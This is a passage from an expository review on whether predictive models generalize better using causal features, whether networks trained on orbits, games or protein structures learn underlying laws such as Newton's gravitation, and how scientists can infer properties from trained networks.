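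θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here ℓ is the loss, f_θ is the predictor with parameters θ, and Q ranges over all distributions that such interventions can produce. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so another predictor may do much better if the new setting differs only mildly from the old one.

People often don't know which inputs are causes, so researchers have developed methods that look for stable relations in data from several settings. Invariant causal prediction, from 2016, searches for sets of inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training setting. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from 2019, extends the idea to inputs such as pixels, which mean little individually. It divides the model into a part φ that computes features from the input and a classifier f that makes predictions from those features. Training then has to solve

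minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f∘φ), where f must minimize Rₑ(f∘φ) in every setting e

Rₑ is the average loss in setting e. In the invented pneumonia example, the metal marker is informative in only one hospital, so no single f based on it is best everywhere. The shadow on the lung is equally informative in all of them, so a classifier based on the shadow alone meets the condition, even though the shadow is an effect of the disease. IRM selects for stability, so it finds causes only if they are the stable features. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalizes differences in loss between the training settings.

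Some theoretical results favor IRM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows that, for certain simple models, ordinary training gives a biased predictor when the data contain confounders or effects of the outcome, while IRM approaches the desired one. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) points out that guarantees for such methods usually require many diverse training settings. Their own guarantee requires the settings to cover, between them, every combination of causal and spurious factors. The settings in real datasets rarely do, and Vuong and colleagues think this helps explain why these methods haven't consistently beaten ordinary training.

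### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt used tables of data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from TableShift, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift. Each dataset divides naturally into settings. For example, they trained models to predict income using data from the United States outside New England, then tested them on data from New England.

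The researchers sorted the inputs with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They classed an input as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the input. The "arguably causal" group included these inputs, plus any that plausibly but not certainly influence the outcome, or that may both influence it and be influenced by it. For income, the causal inputs were age, gender, race and place of birth. Education and occupation were only arguably causal, partly because people need money to study. The researchers classed some kinds of health insurance as effects of income, since people need a certain income to buy them.

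The strict definition sometimes left very few inputs. For predicting whether an intensive care patient would die in the hospital, it kept 5 of 7,491: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. It excluded vital signs because they were only arguably causal.

Nastl and Hardt then trained up to 23 kinds of model on each set of inputs. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks, methods designed for robustness, and causal methods such as IRM and REx. They tried 50 configurations of each and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training settings. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 for the robustness checks.

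The models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the old and new settings in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. They also lost significantly less accuracy in the new settings than the strictly causal models did in seven tasks. The causal models lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

Nastl and Hardt show the accuracies for each task in charts. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give exact figures for a standard neural network and for IRM on some of the same tasks:

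| Task | New setting | Number of inputs (causal / arguably causal / all) | Standard network, old → new | IRM, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 4 / 15 / 23 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 67.9% → 60.2% |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 11 / 21 / 26 | 97.3% → 96.0% | 96.6% → 94.8% |
| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 4 / 17 / 25 | 87.7% → 83.2% | 42.5% → 43.5% |

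On income and unemployment, IRM had identical accuracy in every run, which suggests that it predicted the same outcome for everyone. On diabetes, its accuracy varied widely from run to run.

Some tasks are more informative than others. The income task had one of the largest performance gaps between models using causal inputs and models using all inputs. In the diabetes task, the choice of inputs changed performance by only about one percentage point, and a model that predicted "no diabetes" for everyone did almost as well as the best one.

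Reddy and colleagues also report averages over eight tasks for each set of inputs. For boosted trees, the most accurate method they tried, these were:

| Inputs | Old settings | New settings | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

The strictly causal models did clearly worse, but models using the broader group of arguably causal inputs were nearly as accurate as models using all inputs, and lost about as much accuracy in new settings. Nastl and Hardt likewise couldn't distinguish the losses of the arguably causal set from those of the full set in 15 of their 16 tasks. With three of the five methods that Reddy and colleagues tried, the arguably causal inputs did slightly better than all inputs in the new settings, by at most 1.2 points. These averages come from randomly chosen configurations,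 not tuned ones. The evidence against using only strictly causal inputs is therefore much stronger than the evidence against leaving out inputs that are clearly not causes.

To check whether they had misclassified some inputs, Nastl and Hardt removed or added single inputs and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these selections predicted better in the new setting than the full set of inputs. The exception was a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where models did better at new schools without the input that recorded which skill the question tested. That input is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so the exception doesn't support the hypothesis that causal features predict better in new settings.

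Letting algorithms find the stable or causal inputs didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough training settings, none of the causal learning methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction was feasible in six tasks, and in four of them it found no set of inputs with a stable relation to the outcome. With over 100,000 records, as in the income task, even a very small instability is enough for the method to reject a set. Two older algorithms that infer causal graphs from patterns of correlation picked high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt had classified it as an effect.

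### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, but they don't think their results refute the theory. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* identifies where the assumptions fail in the tasks on income, public health insurance and voting. Race and place of birth, two of the four causes of income, had some of the least stable relations to income across settings. Many non-causal inputs had relations to the outcome that hardly changed, so models that used all inputs could rely on them.

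The reply suggests that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the unstable causes or lacked data on confounders. A cause can also look unstable because the model leaves out another cause. Suppose 60% of people with a degree and 20% of people without one have a high income, in every region and regardless of where they were born. If a quarter of immigrants in one region have degrees, 30% of them will have a high income. If half of those in New England have degrees, 40% will. The relation between place of birth and income changes even though the effect of a degree doesn't. A model that includes education wouldn't have this problem, which may be one reason why the arguably causal inputs predicted so much better than the strictly causal ones.

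Some causal effects may also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. They add that social scientists generally don't expect causal relations to be universal, so these results may surprise machine learning researchers most.

The reply includes a simulation in which causal inputs do win. The outcome is

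y = ax + s·br + noise

where x is the causal input, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. (The reply uses several non-causal inputs, but one is enough to see what happens.) Let b be 1, let r and the noise each have variance 1, and let r be independent of x. A model with both inputs learns to predict ax + r, so its mean squared error in a new setting is 1 + (1 − s)². A model with only x has an error of 1 + s². The two are equal when s is one half, so the relation with r must lose half its strength before leaving r out pays off. If the relation reverses completely, as in the reply's simulation, s is −1 and the errors are 5 and 2.

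In this equation, r influences y just as x does, so one could equally call r a cause whose effect changes. The simulation therefore supports using stable inputs, but it doesn't show that causes are the stable ones.

Reddy and colleagues (*When Shifts Happen*, ICLR 2026) mostly blame hidden confounders whose distribution changes between settings. For example, each hour of tutoring might raise a pupil's test score by one point. At one school, pupils get one or two hours and score 5 or 6. At a school with poorer children, they get three or four hours and score 2 or 3. A straight line fitted to all four results falls by one point per hour, because poverty affects both tutoring and scores. At a third school, where pupils are as well off as at the first but get three or four hours, this line predicts scores of 3.5 and 2.5, while the actual scores would be 7 and 8.

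Tutoring affects scores, but a model that uses only tutoring still fails. Adding the share of pupils eligible for free meals would help because it indicates how poor a school is, even though eligibility itself doesn't affect scores. Reddy and colleagues argue that non-causal inputs often help in this way, and that models should learn how relations differ between settings rather than look for one that holds everywhere.

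Nastl and Hardt's data partly support this. When they removed non-causal inputs one at a time, removing some of them, such as the year, noticeably lowered accuracy in new settings. The year carries information about the state of the economy. The evidence for hidden confounding itself is less direct. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in each dataset and treated finding them together as a sign of hidden confounding, but effects that really differ between settings could produce the same combination of shifts.

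### Where causal restrictions have helped

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a study of lung cancer. They trained models on observational data about smoking, diet and lung volume, and used them to predict the results of a randomized trial. Lung volume was a collider, meaning that two other variables influenced it, and including it distorted the estimated effect of smoking. Models that included lung volume still did better on new observational data, where it had the same relations to the other variables as in the training data. In the trial, the selection of participants broke those relations, and models with only smoking and diet did better.

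Pichler and Hartig knew the causal graph because they had written the simulation. The evidence from real data is more modest. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) presents a method meant to remove spurious features from descriptions of molecules. On one chemistry dataset, the method's error rose from 4.41 on familiar kinds of molecules to 5.53 on unfamiliar ones, while a non-causal method's error rose from 4.10 to 5.74. The causal method had the lowest error on unfamiliar data in 6 of 10 comparisons.

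*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new inputs, but doesn't strictly exclude non-causes. In artificial shifts that preserved the causal mechanisms, the method's performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. It also kept 91% to 95% of its performance in three natural shifts, where the state or year of US census data changed. In two of those three, one of the correlation-based methods did worse than the original inputs alone. These results don't conflict with Nastl and Hardt's, since a method that merely favors causes can keep other useful inputs.

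### Why the theorems still stand

The success of ignoring causality in 16 real tasks is consistent with Richens and Everitt's proof that robust agents must have learned the causal structure of their environment. That structure includes effects as well as causes, and an agent that knows it can use both to make predictions.

In the earlier two-variable example, consider the world where Y causes X. Y is 1 in 60% of cases, and X equals Y in 80%. A model that may use only causes of Y has no inputs at all, so it always guesses 1. Its accuracy compares with that of two alternatives as follows:

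| Predictor | Nothing changes | Someone sets X to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses that Y equals X | 80% | 40% |
| Uses only causes of Y | 60% | 60% |
| Knows the causal graph and is told about the change | 80% | 60% |

The agent with the causal graph uses X while it is informative and ignores it once it learns that someone has set it. The causes-only model never benefits from X, and the model that always uses X keeps relying on it even after someone has set it. Nastl and Hardt compared the last two kinds of model. Their models received no information about what had changed, so they could not adjust as the theorems require.

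The size of the shift matters too. If someone sets X to 0 in a share q of the new cases, without announcing it, the model that always uses X is right in a share 0.8 − 0.4q of all the new cases. It beats the causes-only model when q is below one half. Moving from one US region to another may change many things slightly without breaking the link between a condition and its effects for as much as half the population.

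The theorems also measure regret rather than accuracy. In the example, the agent with the causal graph loses 20 points of accuracy when someone sets X to 0, but its regret is zero because nobody could do better. Losing accuracy in a new setting therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks causal knowledge, since the new setting may be harder. If IRM did give everyone the same answer in the income task, the more common answer was right for 68% of people in the training regions but only 60% in New England.

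### When causes are the better choice

Causal features should have the greatest advantage when people directly change the other inputs. If a public health campaign gave blood pressure drugs to everyone who needed them, a diabetes model that relied on high blood pressure would start to miss cases. The campaign would not affect a model based on education and past smoking.

Even then, a list of causes may not be enough. Nastl and Hardt mention a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk of dying below that of other patients. A model trained on these records would rate asthma patients as low-risk, and doctors relying on it might send them home without the treatment that had protected them. Asthma did influence survival, through the hospitals'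 policy, so restricting the model to causes would not have removed asthma from it. The model would have to represent treatment as a step between asthma and survival, which is the kind of structural knowledge the theorems concern.

Causes also have to be in the data and measured well. According to the reply to Nastl and Hardt, a noisy measurement of a cause may predict worse than a clean measurement of something else. In several of the 16 tasks, the strictly causal models had only four or five inputs, so they probably couldn't have predicted much in any setting.

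Often nobody knows in advance which non-causal inputs will remain stable, but a few labeled cases from the new setting can help. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer model applied to patients with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different in the new patients, so doctors know to leave it out. Another may have changed. The choice is then between a model that uses only the causes of skin cancer and one that also uses the second symptom.

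Kostin and colleagues prove for linear models that the number of labeled patients needed to pick the better candidate grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors on the new patients. With far fewer, no algorithm can choose reliably. A difference of 0.1 requires on the order of ten patients, and a difference of 0.01 requires on the order of a hundred. The difference tends to be large when the new setting is very different from the old one, so causal knowledge is most useful in those cases. When the difference is too small to detect, choosing the wrong candidate does little harm.

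## Does an accurate predictor contain the law behind the data?

The law behind a real dataset is rarely known, so it is hard to check what a network has learned from the data. Some researchers instead train networks on data from a process whose law they already know, and look for that law in the trained network. Planetary motion is a popular choice because astronomers could predict it long before they could explain it.

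In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He also found that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. These rules predict where Mars will be next year, but they don't mention forces. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, the equation yields Kepler's rules and covers problems that those rules don't, such as the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

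The orbits contain information about the force. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates toward the sun at 4π²r/T². If T² = kr³ for some constant k, as Kepler found, this equals 4π²/(kr²), so the acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A network that predicts orbits could in principle have learned this pattern too.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

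In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each. The network learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, given at regular intervals. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, so the network handled positions the way a language model handles words. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

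Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small dataset) to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. They gave it the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. To find out what law fit its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of 1,000 predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so symbolic regression was not the source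 of the failure.

The orbits may not have contained everything the network needed. A light planet and a heavy one that start from the same place at the same velocity follow practically the same path around the sun, so the path doesn't reveal the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within a system only the distance varies, so a force of 8 units at one distance must be 2 units at twice that distance. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. This network did about as badly, and its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

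Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. It seems at least as likely that the network had no law. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and a search for short formulas returns one even when none fits well.

In a smaller test, three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. They had to predict the force at the remaining positions without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Companies have since released much stronger models, so this result is out of date as a measure of ability. It is still a useful example because the models could certainly have written down Newton's law if asked, but they failed to apply it to a problem that didn't mention it.

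### The inductive bias probe

Fine-tuning on a few examples tests a network's inductive bias, the tendency that made the network in the stars-and-moons example classify by location. Every learner needs such a tendency, because no learning algorithm does better than any other on average if every possible rule is equally likely to have produced the data. This is roughly the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996.

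In a toy example, a robot starts at position 1 on a line with only two positions, and it can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "stay" and "right, left" end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2. Someone labels each of these four sequences 0 or 1 and reveals that "stay" is 0 and "right" is 1.

If all 16 ways of labeling the four sequences are equally likely, the revealed labels give no information about the other two, and every learner will be right half the time. But if the label depends only on where the robot ends up, only four labelings are possible, and the revealed labels imply that "right, left" is 0 and "right, stay" is 1. A learner that tends to generalize by position will get both right, and Vafa and colleagues would say its inductive bias is toward this world model.

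Their probe tests for such a bias in five steps:

1. Choose a world model that assigns a state to every input. In the example, the state is the robot's final position.
2. Give each state a random label, and make a small dataset in which every input has the label of its state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new random labels (they used 100 datasets of 100 examples each).
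5. For many pairs of inputs, count how often the network gave both the same label.

Two measures summarize the counts:

same-state score = P(same prediction, given the same state)
different-state score = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

Two different states should still get the same label half the time, because the labels are random. In the example, suppose that three learners see only the labels of "stay" and "right", and that we average over all the labels the two positions could have:

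| The learner generalizes by | Same prediction for sequences with the same final position | Same prediction for sequences with different final positions |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | 100% | 50% |
| First move | 75% | 75% |
| Nothing (it always predicts 0) | 100% | 100% |

The last learner shows why the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state.

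Because the states of planets vary continuously, the version of the probe used for orbits had no yes-or-no labels. Its outputs were weighted sums of a planet's position, velocity and mass, and it tested whether the network made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The network often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and it also made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

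### Lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained on move sequences from a longer version of the robot's line, with up to five positions, and from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. The networks were given only lists of moves, not the board. Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers to read the board from the internal activity of such networks. But a classifier may find several descriptions of the board in the same activity, and it can't show which one the network uses.

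The networks hardly ever made an illegal move. Their top prediction was legal every time on the five-position line and between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Their scores on the probe were much less impressive. The table includes an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time:

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different state | Othello, same state | Othello, different state |
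|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, training the transformer on 20 million games did not change its same-state score but lowered its different-state score.

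Yet the same training raised the transformer's accuracy when the new task was to tell which player had more tiles. It scored 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that hadn't seen the games, so it had learned something about the board that it could use for another purpose. The probe may be too strict here, because it labels boards at random, and two boards that differ in only one square can get different labels. A network that encoded every square might still treat such boards alike, which would lower its different-state score. However, Vafa and colleagues found that the architectures with better probe scores also tended to do better on three new tasks about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

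They also have evidence that the networks instead used partial information about the board that was enough to determine the legal moves. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the transformer was worse at telling such boards apart, with a different-state score of 0.46 compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, the networks often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

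The networks must encode more than this. On the five-position line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves. But "left" becomes illegal after one step left from position 2 and after two steps left from position 3, so a network that never makes an illegal move must distinguish these positions. It has this information but doesn't rely on it when generalizing from a few examples.

### Three biases that were missing

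The results on orbits and forces could also mean that the transformer was a poor choice for learning physics. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified three inductive biases that the transformer lacked and added them one at a time. They used a simpler setting, with one planet, a sun of fixed mass and 100 positions per orbit.

Spatial smoothness was missing because of the bins. At the start of training, the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and far from bin 6,000, just as a language model has none about which words are related. Liu and colleagues examined the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to read the coordinates from its internal codes for the bins. A weighted sum of the numbers in each code accounted for only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds.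 A network with such a poor map can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. In small experiments, when the number of bins doubled, the network needed a little more than twice as much data to learn an equally good map. The simplest remedy was to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Ordinary numbers made the predictions unstable. When the network continued an orbit from its own earlier predictions, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. This may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better than ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong positions. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

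The network now predicted orbits well, but it had still not found Newton's law. What it lacked was temporal locality, the assumption that the near future depends only on the immediate past. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose the sun is at (0, 0) and the acceleration toward it is 1/r² in suitable units. A planet is now at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If no force acted on it, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) in the next step. The sun's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), on its circular orbit.

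Liu and colleagues therefore limited how many past positions the network could use. They then measured how well a weighted sum of its internal activity matched the force, and how well it matched the quantities that describe the shape of the ellipse. The figures are shares of the variation, so 1 is a perfect match:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
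| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network calculated something very close to the Newtonian force when it was given two positions, but when it was given 100, it fitted a Keplerian ellipse to the whole path and continued along the curve.

The failure that Vafa and colleagues found therefore comes from a certain type of network and training, not from prediction itself. A transformer can learn to represent forces by predicting positions, without being trained on any forces. But choosing the more accurate network would mean choosing the Keplerian one over the Newtonian one. The Keplerian network, which had the longer memory, made smaller errors because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

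Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for. They describe their three biases as minimal and general, which is fair for the first two. But they chose the third, which limits the network to two positions, because Newton's mechanics needs exactly two. Researchers studying an unknown process could try several lengths of memory, but they would need a reason other than accuracy to prefer the shortest.

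With one sun and one planet, Kepler's ellipses are as correct a description as Newton's law. If someone added a second sun, the orbits would no longer be ellipses, but Newton's law would still hold. Only under changes of that kind would the theorems on general agents require something like Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

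### Proteins with altered binding sites

Biologists don't have a complete law for their data, but they know enough physics to predict what effects some changes should have. Many drugs are ligands, small molecules that attach to a protein at a pocket called the binding site. Since 2024, systems such as AlphaFold3 have predicted a protein's shape and its ligand's position together, an approach known as co-folding. On a standard test, AlphaFold3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). If the binding site is known in advance, it gets over 93% right, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based program.

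Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions respond to changes in the binding site. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds the cell's energy carrier, ATP. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 amino acids that touch it, in three different ways, and gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also simulated the forces between the atoms to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound:

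| Change to the binding site | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four place ATP correctly |
| All 11 become glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep ATP in the same position |
| All 11 become phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two leave ATP entirely in the pocket, and two move it only partly |
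| Each becomes an amino acid with very different properties | 0% | ATP stays in the original site |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, since the simulation also leaves ATP in the pocket 42% of the time. The predictions for the other two changes are clear failures, because the pocket no longer has room for the ligand and some of the predicted structures contain overlapping atoms.

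All four systems had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so they might have memorized it. But the result was similar for MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule, which was not in any of their training data. Three of the four placed the molecule correctly and kept it there through all three changes, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom never placed it correctly. Masters and colleagues then altered 285 proteins and ran them through AlphaFold3. Under each type of change, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

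Although the systems have to put the ligand somewhere and were trained on ligands that do bind, they could have moved it to another part of the protein's surface, and they mostly didn't. Masters and colleagues suggest that this is because most of these systems look up related proteins and use them as clues to the structure. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects which relatives they find, so they get nearly the same clues as before. The protein's family works like the hospital's metal marker in the pneumonia example, because it indicates where the ligand goes but has nothing to do with the forces that hold it there.

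The predictions did respond to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues attached more and more methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which makes it bulkier and prevents it from forming the bonds that hold it in its binding pocket. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved it out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their simulation, the molecule with one methyl group still stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 may have moved it out too early.

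### Results for newer systems

Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, also predicts how strongly a ligand binds. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews tests of how well it picks out true binders from a list of candidates. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored about 0.75, while traditional docking programs scored between 0.58 and 0.65. But Bret and colleagues found that its predictions hardly changed when they altered key amino acids in the binding site, and in some cases stayed the same even when they swapped the target protein for a different one.

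It isn't clear what Boltz-2 relies on instead. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics* reports that Boltz-2 does better when the true binders resemble molecules in its training data, which suggests memorization. Bret and colleagues found no obvious bias of this kind in their data. The pattern is more consistent for ligand placement. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that the accuracy of current systems depends strongly on similarity to their training data, however one measures success.

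Structure predictors also make errors when only the protein is changed. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that replacing between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible left the predicted structures the same, when physically they should have changed. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds that AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 were both poor at predicting how much a single mutation deforms a protein, especially when the effect was large.

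The most detailed study of Boltz-2, *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026), gives a more mixed picture. Proteins change shape all the time, and physics determines that they spend more time in shapes with lower free energy. Hasyim developed a way to measure how often Boltz-2 generates even very rare shapes, and compared the results with experiments and energy calculations.

The proportions were wrong in nearly every case. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 generates unfolded shapes only 0.0025% of the time. At room temperature, the measured proportions correspond to a free energy difference between the folded and unfolded states of about 0.1 kilocalories per mole, and those from Boltz-2 to more than 6. Boltz-2 also generated the antibiotic aurodox with some parts mirrored. The real molecule has a fixed handedness at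 11 points, and at 8 of them Boltz-2 got it wrong about half the time.

Other results are hard to explain by memorization. EF-Tu, a protein that bacteria use to build other proteins, has a compact form and an open form, and both were in the training data. Boltz-2 also produced a half-open form that was not in the training data. One standard method of calculating energies gives an energy minimum at this form, as expected of a real intermediate, but a second method doesn't. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned some physics and memorized structures.

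### What would count as having learned a law

Part of the disagreement over such results is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term surprisingly ambiguous and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. By this definition, Liu and colleagues' Keplerian and Newtonian networks both have world models. Whether a network has learned a particular law is a narrower question, and researchers have used at least three criteria to answer it.

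The easiest criterion to meet is that people can decode the relevant quantity from the network's internal activity. Taken literally, this requires almost nothing. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun's mass is fixed, so the force depends only on the planet's position, which is one of the network's inputs. The information is therefore present before any training. They measured whether the force can be decoded simply, as a weighted sum of the internal activity, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is good evidence that training produced this form in one network more than in the other.

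A network might contain such a quantity without using it, so another criterion is that its predictions depend on the quantity in the right way. Researchers can test this by altering the network's internal activity. In the circular-orbit example, doubling the encoded force should move the predicted position from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.940, 0.199). Liu and colleagues relied on decoding instead. But a network that is given only two positions can hardly predict the third accurately without calculating something equivalent to the force, so such a network probably does use the force.

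The third criterion is that the network extrapolates in line with the law, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested with their probe and Masters and colleagues with their altered proteins. It comes closest to what scientists want from a law, and they can test for it without looking inside the network. (It wouldn't satisfy Boge, who denies that a network has a model of its own before a scientist builds one from it.)

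But a network can fail such a test for more than one reason. The language models failed to apply a law they could have stated. Kepler would also have failed a test on gravitational forces, even though he had found regularities in the orbits. A failure shows that the network doesn't generalize by the law being tested, but not how it does generalize.

Different kinds of test lead to different conclusions about Boltz-2. *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026) used the model's internal activity to predict properties of small molecules on their own, a task it was never trained for. Boltz-2 beat the other single models on 9 of 22 tasks. It also clearly outperformed a network of similar design and size trained on 884 million separate molecules, although Boltz-2 had trained on only 750,000 complexes of proteins and ligands. People can therefore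 decode a good deal of chemistry from its internal activity. Boltz-2 may have extrapolated in line with physics when it predicted a half-open form of EF-Tu, but it did not when it failed to respond to altered binding sites. The last result matters most to a biologist who wants to know whether a mutation will make a tumor resistant to a drug, because she needs to predict the effect of that kind of change.

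## Can scientists recover what a network has learned?

Altering a protein's binding site can show that AlphaFold3 ignores some of the physics, but not what it learned instead. Scientists have two main ways to find out what a trained network has learned. They can treat the whole network as a single function and use it to estimate a quantity they care about, or look inside it for patterns that correspond to things in the world.

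### Estimating a property from the whole function

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out the first approach. They agree with Boge that a network's weights generally have no counterpart in the world. In their running example, a researcher called Laura uses records from Portuguese schools, which grade from 0 to 20, to study how language skills and math skills are related. She starts with a linear regression:

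math grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The regression predicts a math grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55. Each additional point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in math (95% interval: 0.63 to 0.91).

Laura then trains a three-layer network on everything the records contain about the students. On held-out students, the mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error falls from four points to about three. Some of that gain must come from the extra inputs. But she can no longer find the answer to her question in any single number in the model.

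Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what a perfectly trained network would compute. If the loss is the squared error, the function with the lowest possible expected loss gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs, E[Y | X = x]. This holds whatever the network's weights are. Laura can therefore use the network to estimate any quantity that depends only on these averages and on how common each combination of inputs is. She wants to know one such quantity, the average math grade among students with a given Portuguese grade.

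The following table is an invented version with 100 students and two inputs:

| Portuguese grade | Study time | Students | Predicted math grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | short | 40 | 9 |
| 10 | long | 10 | 13 |
| 14 | short | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | long | 40 | 14 |

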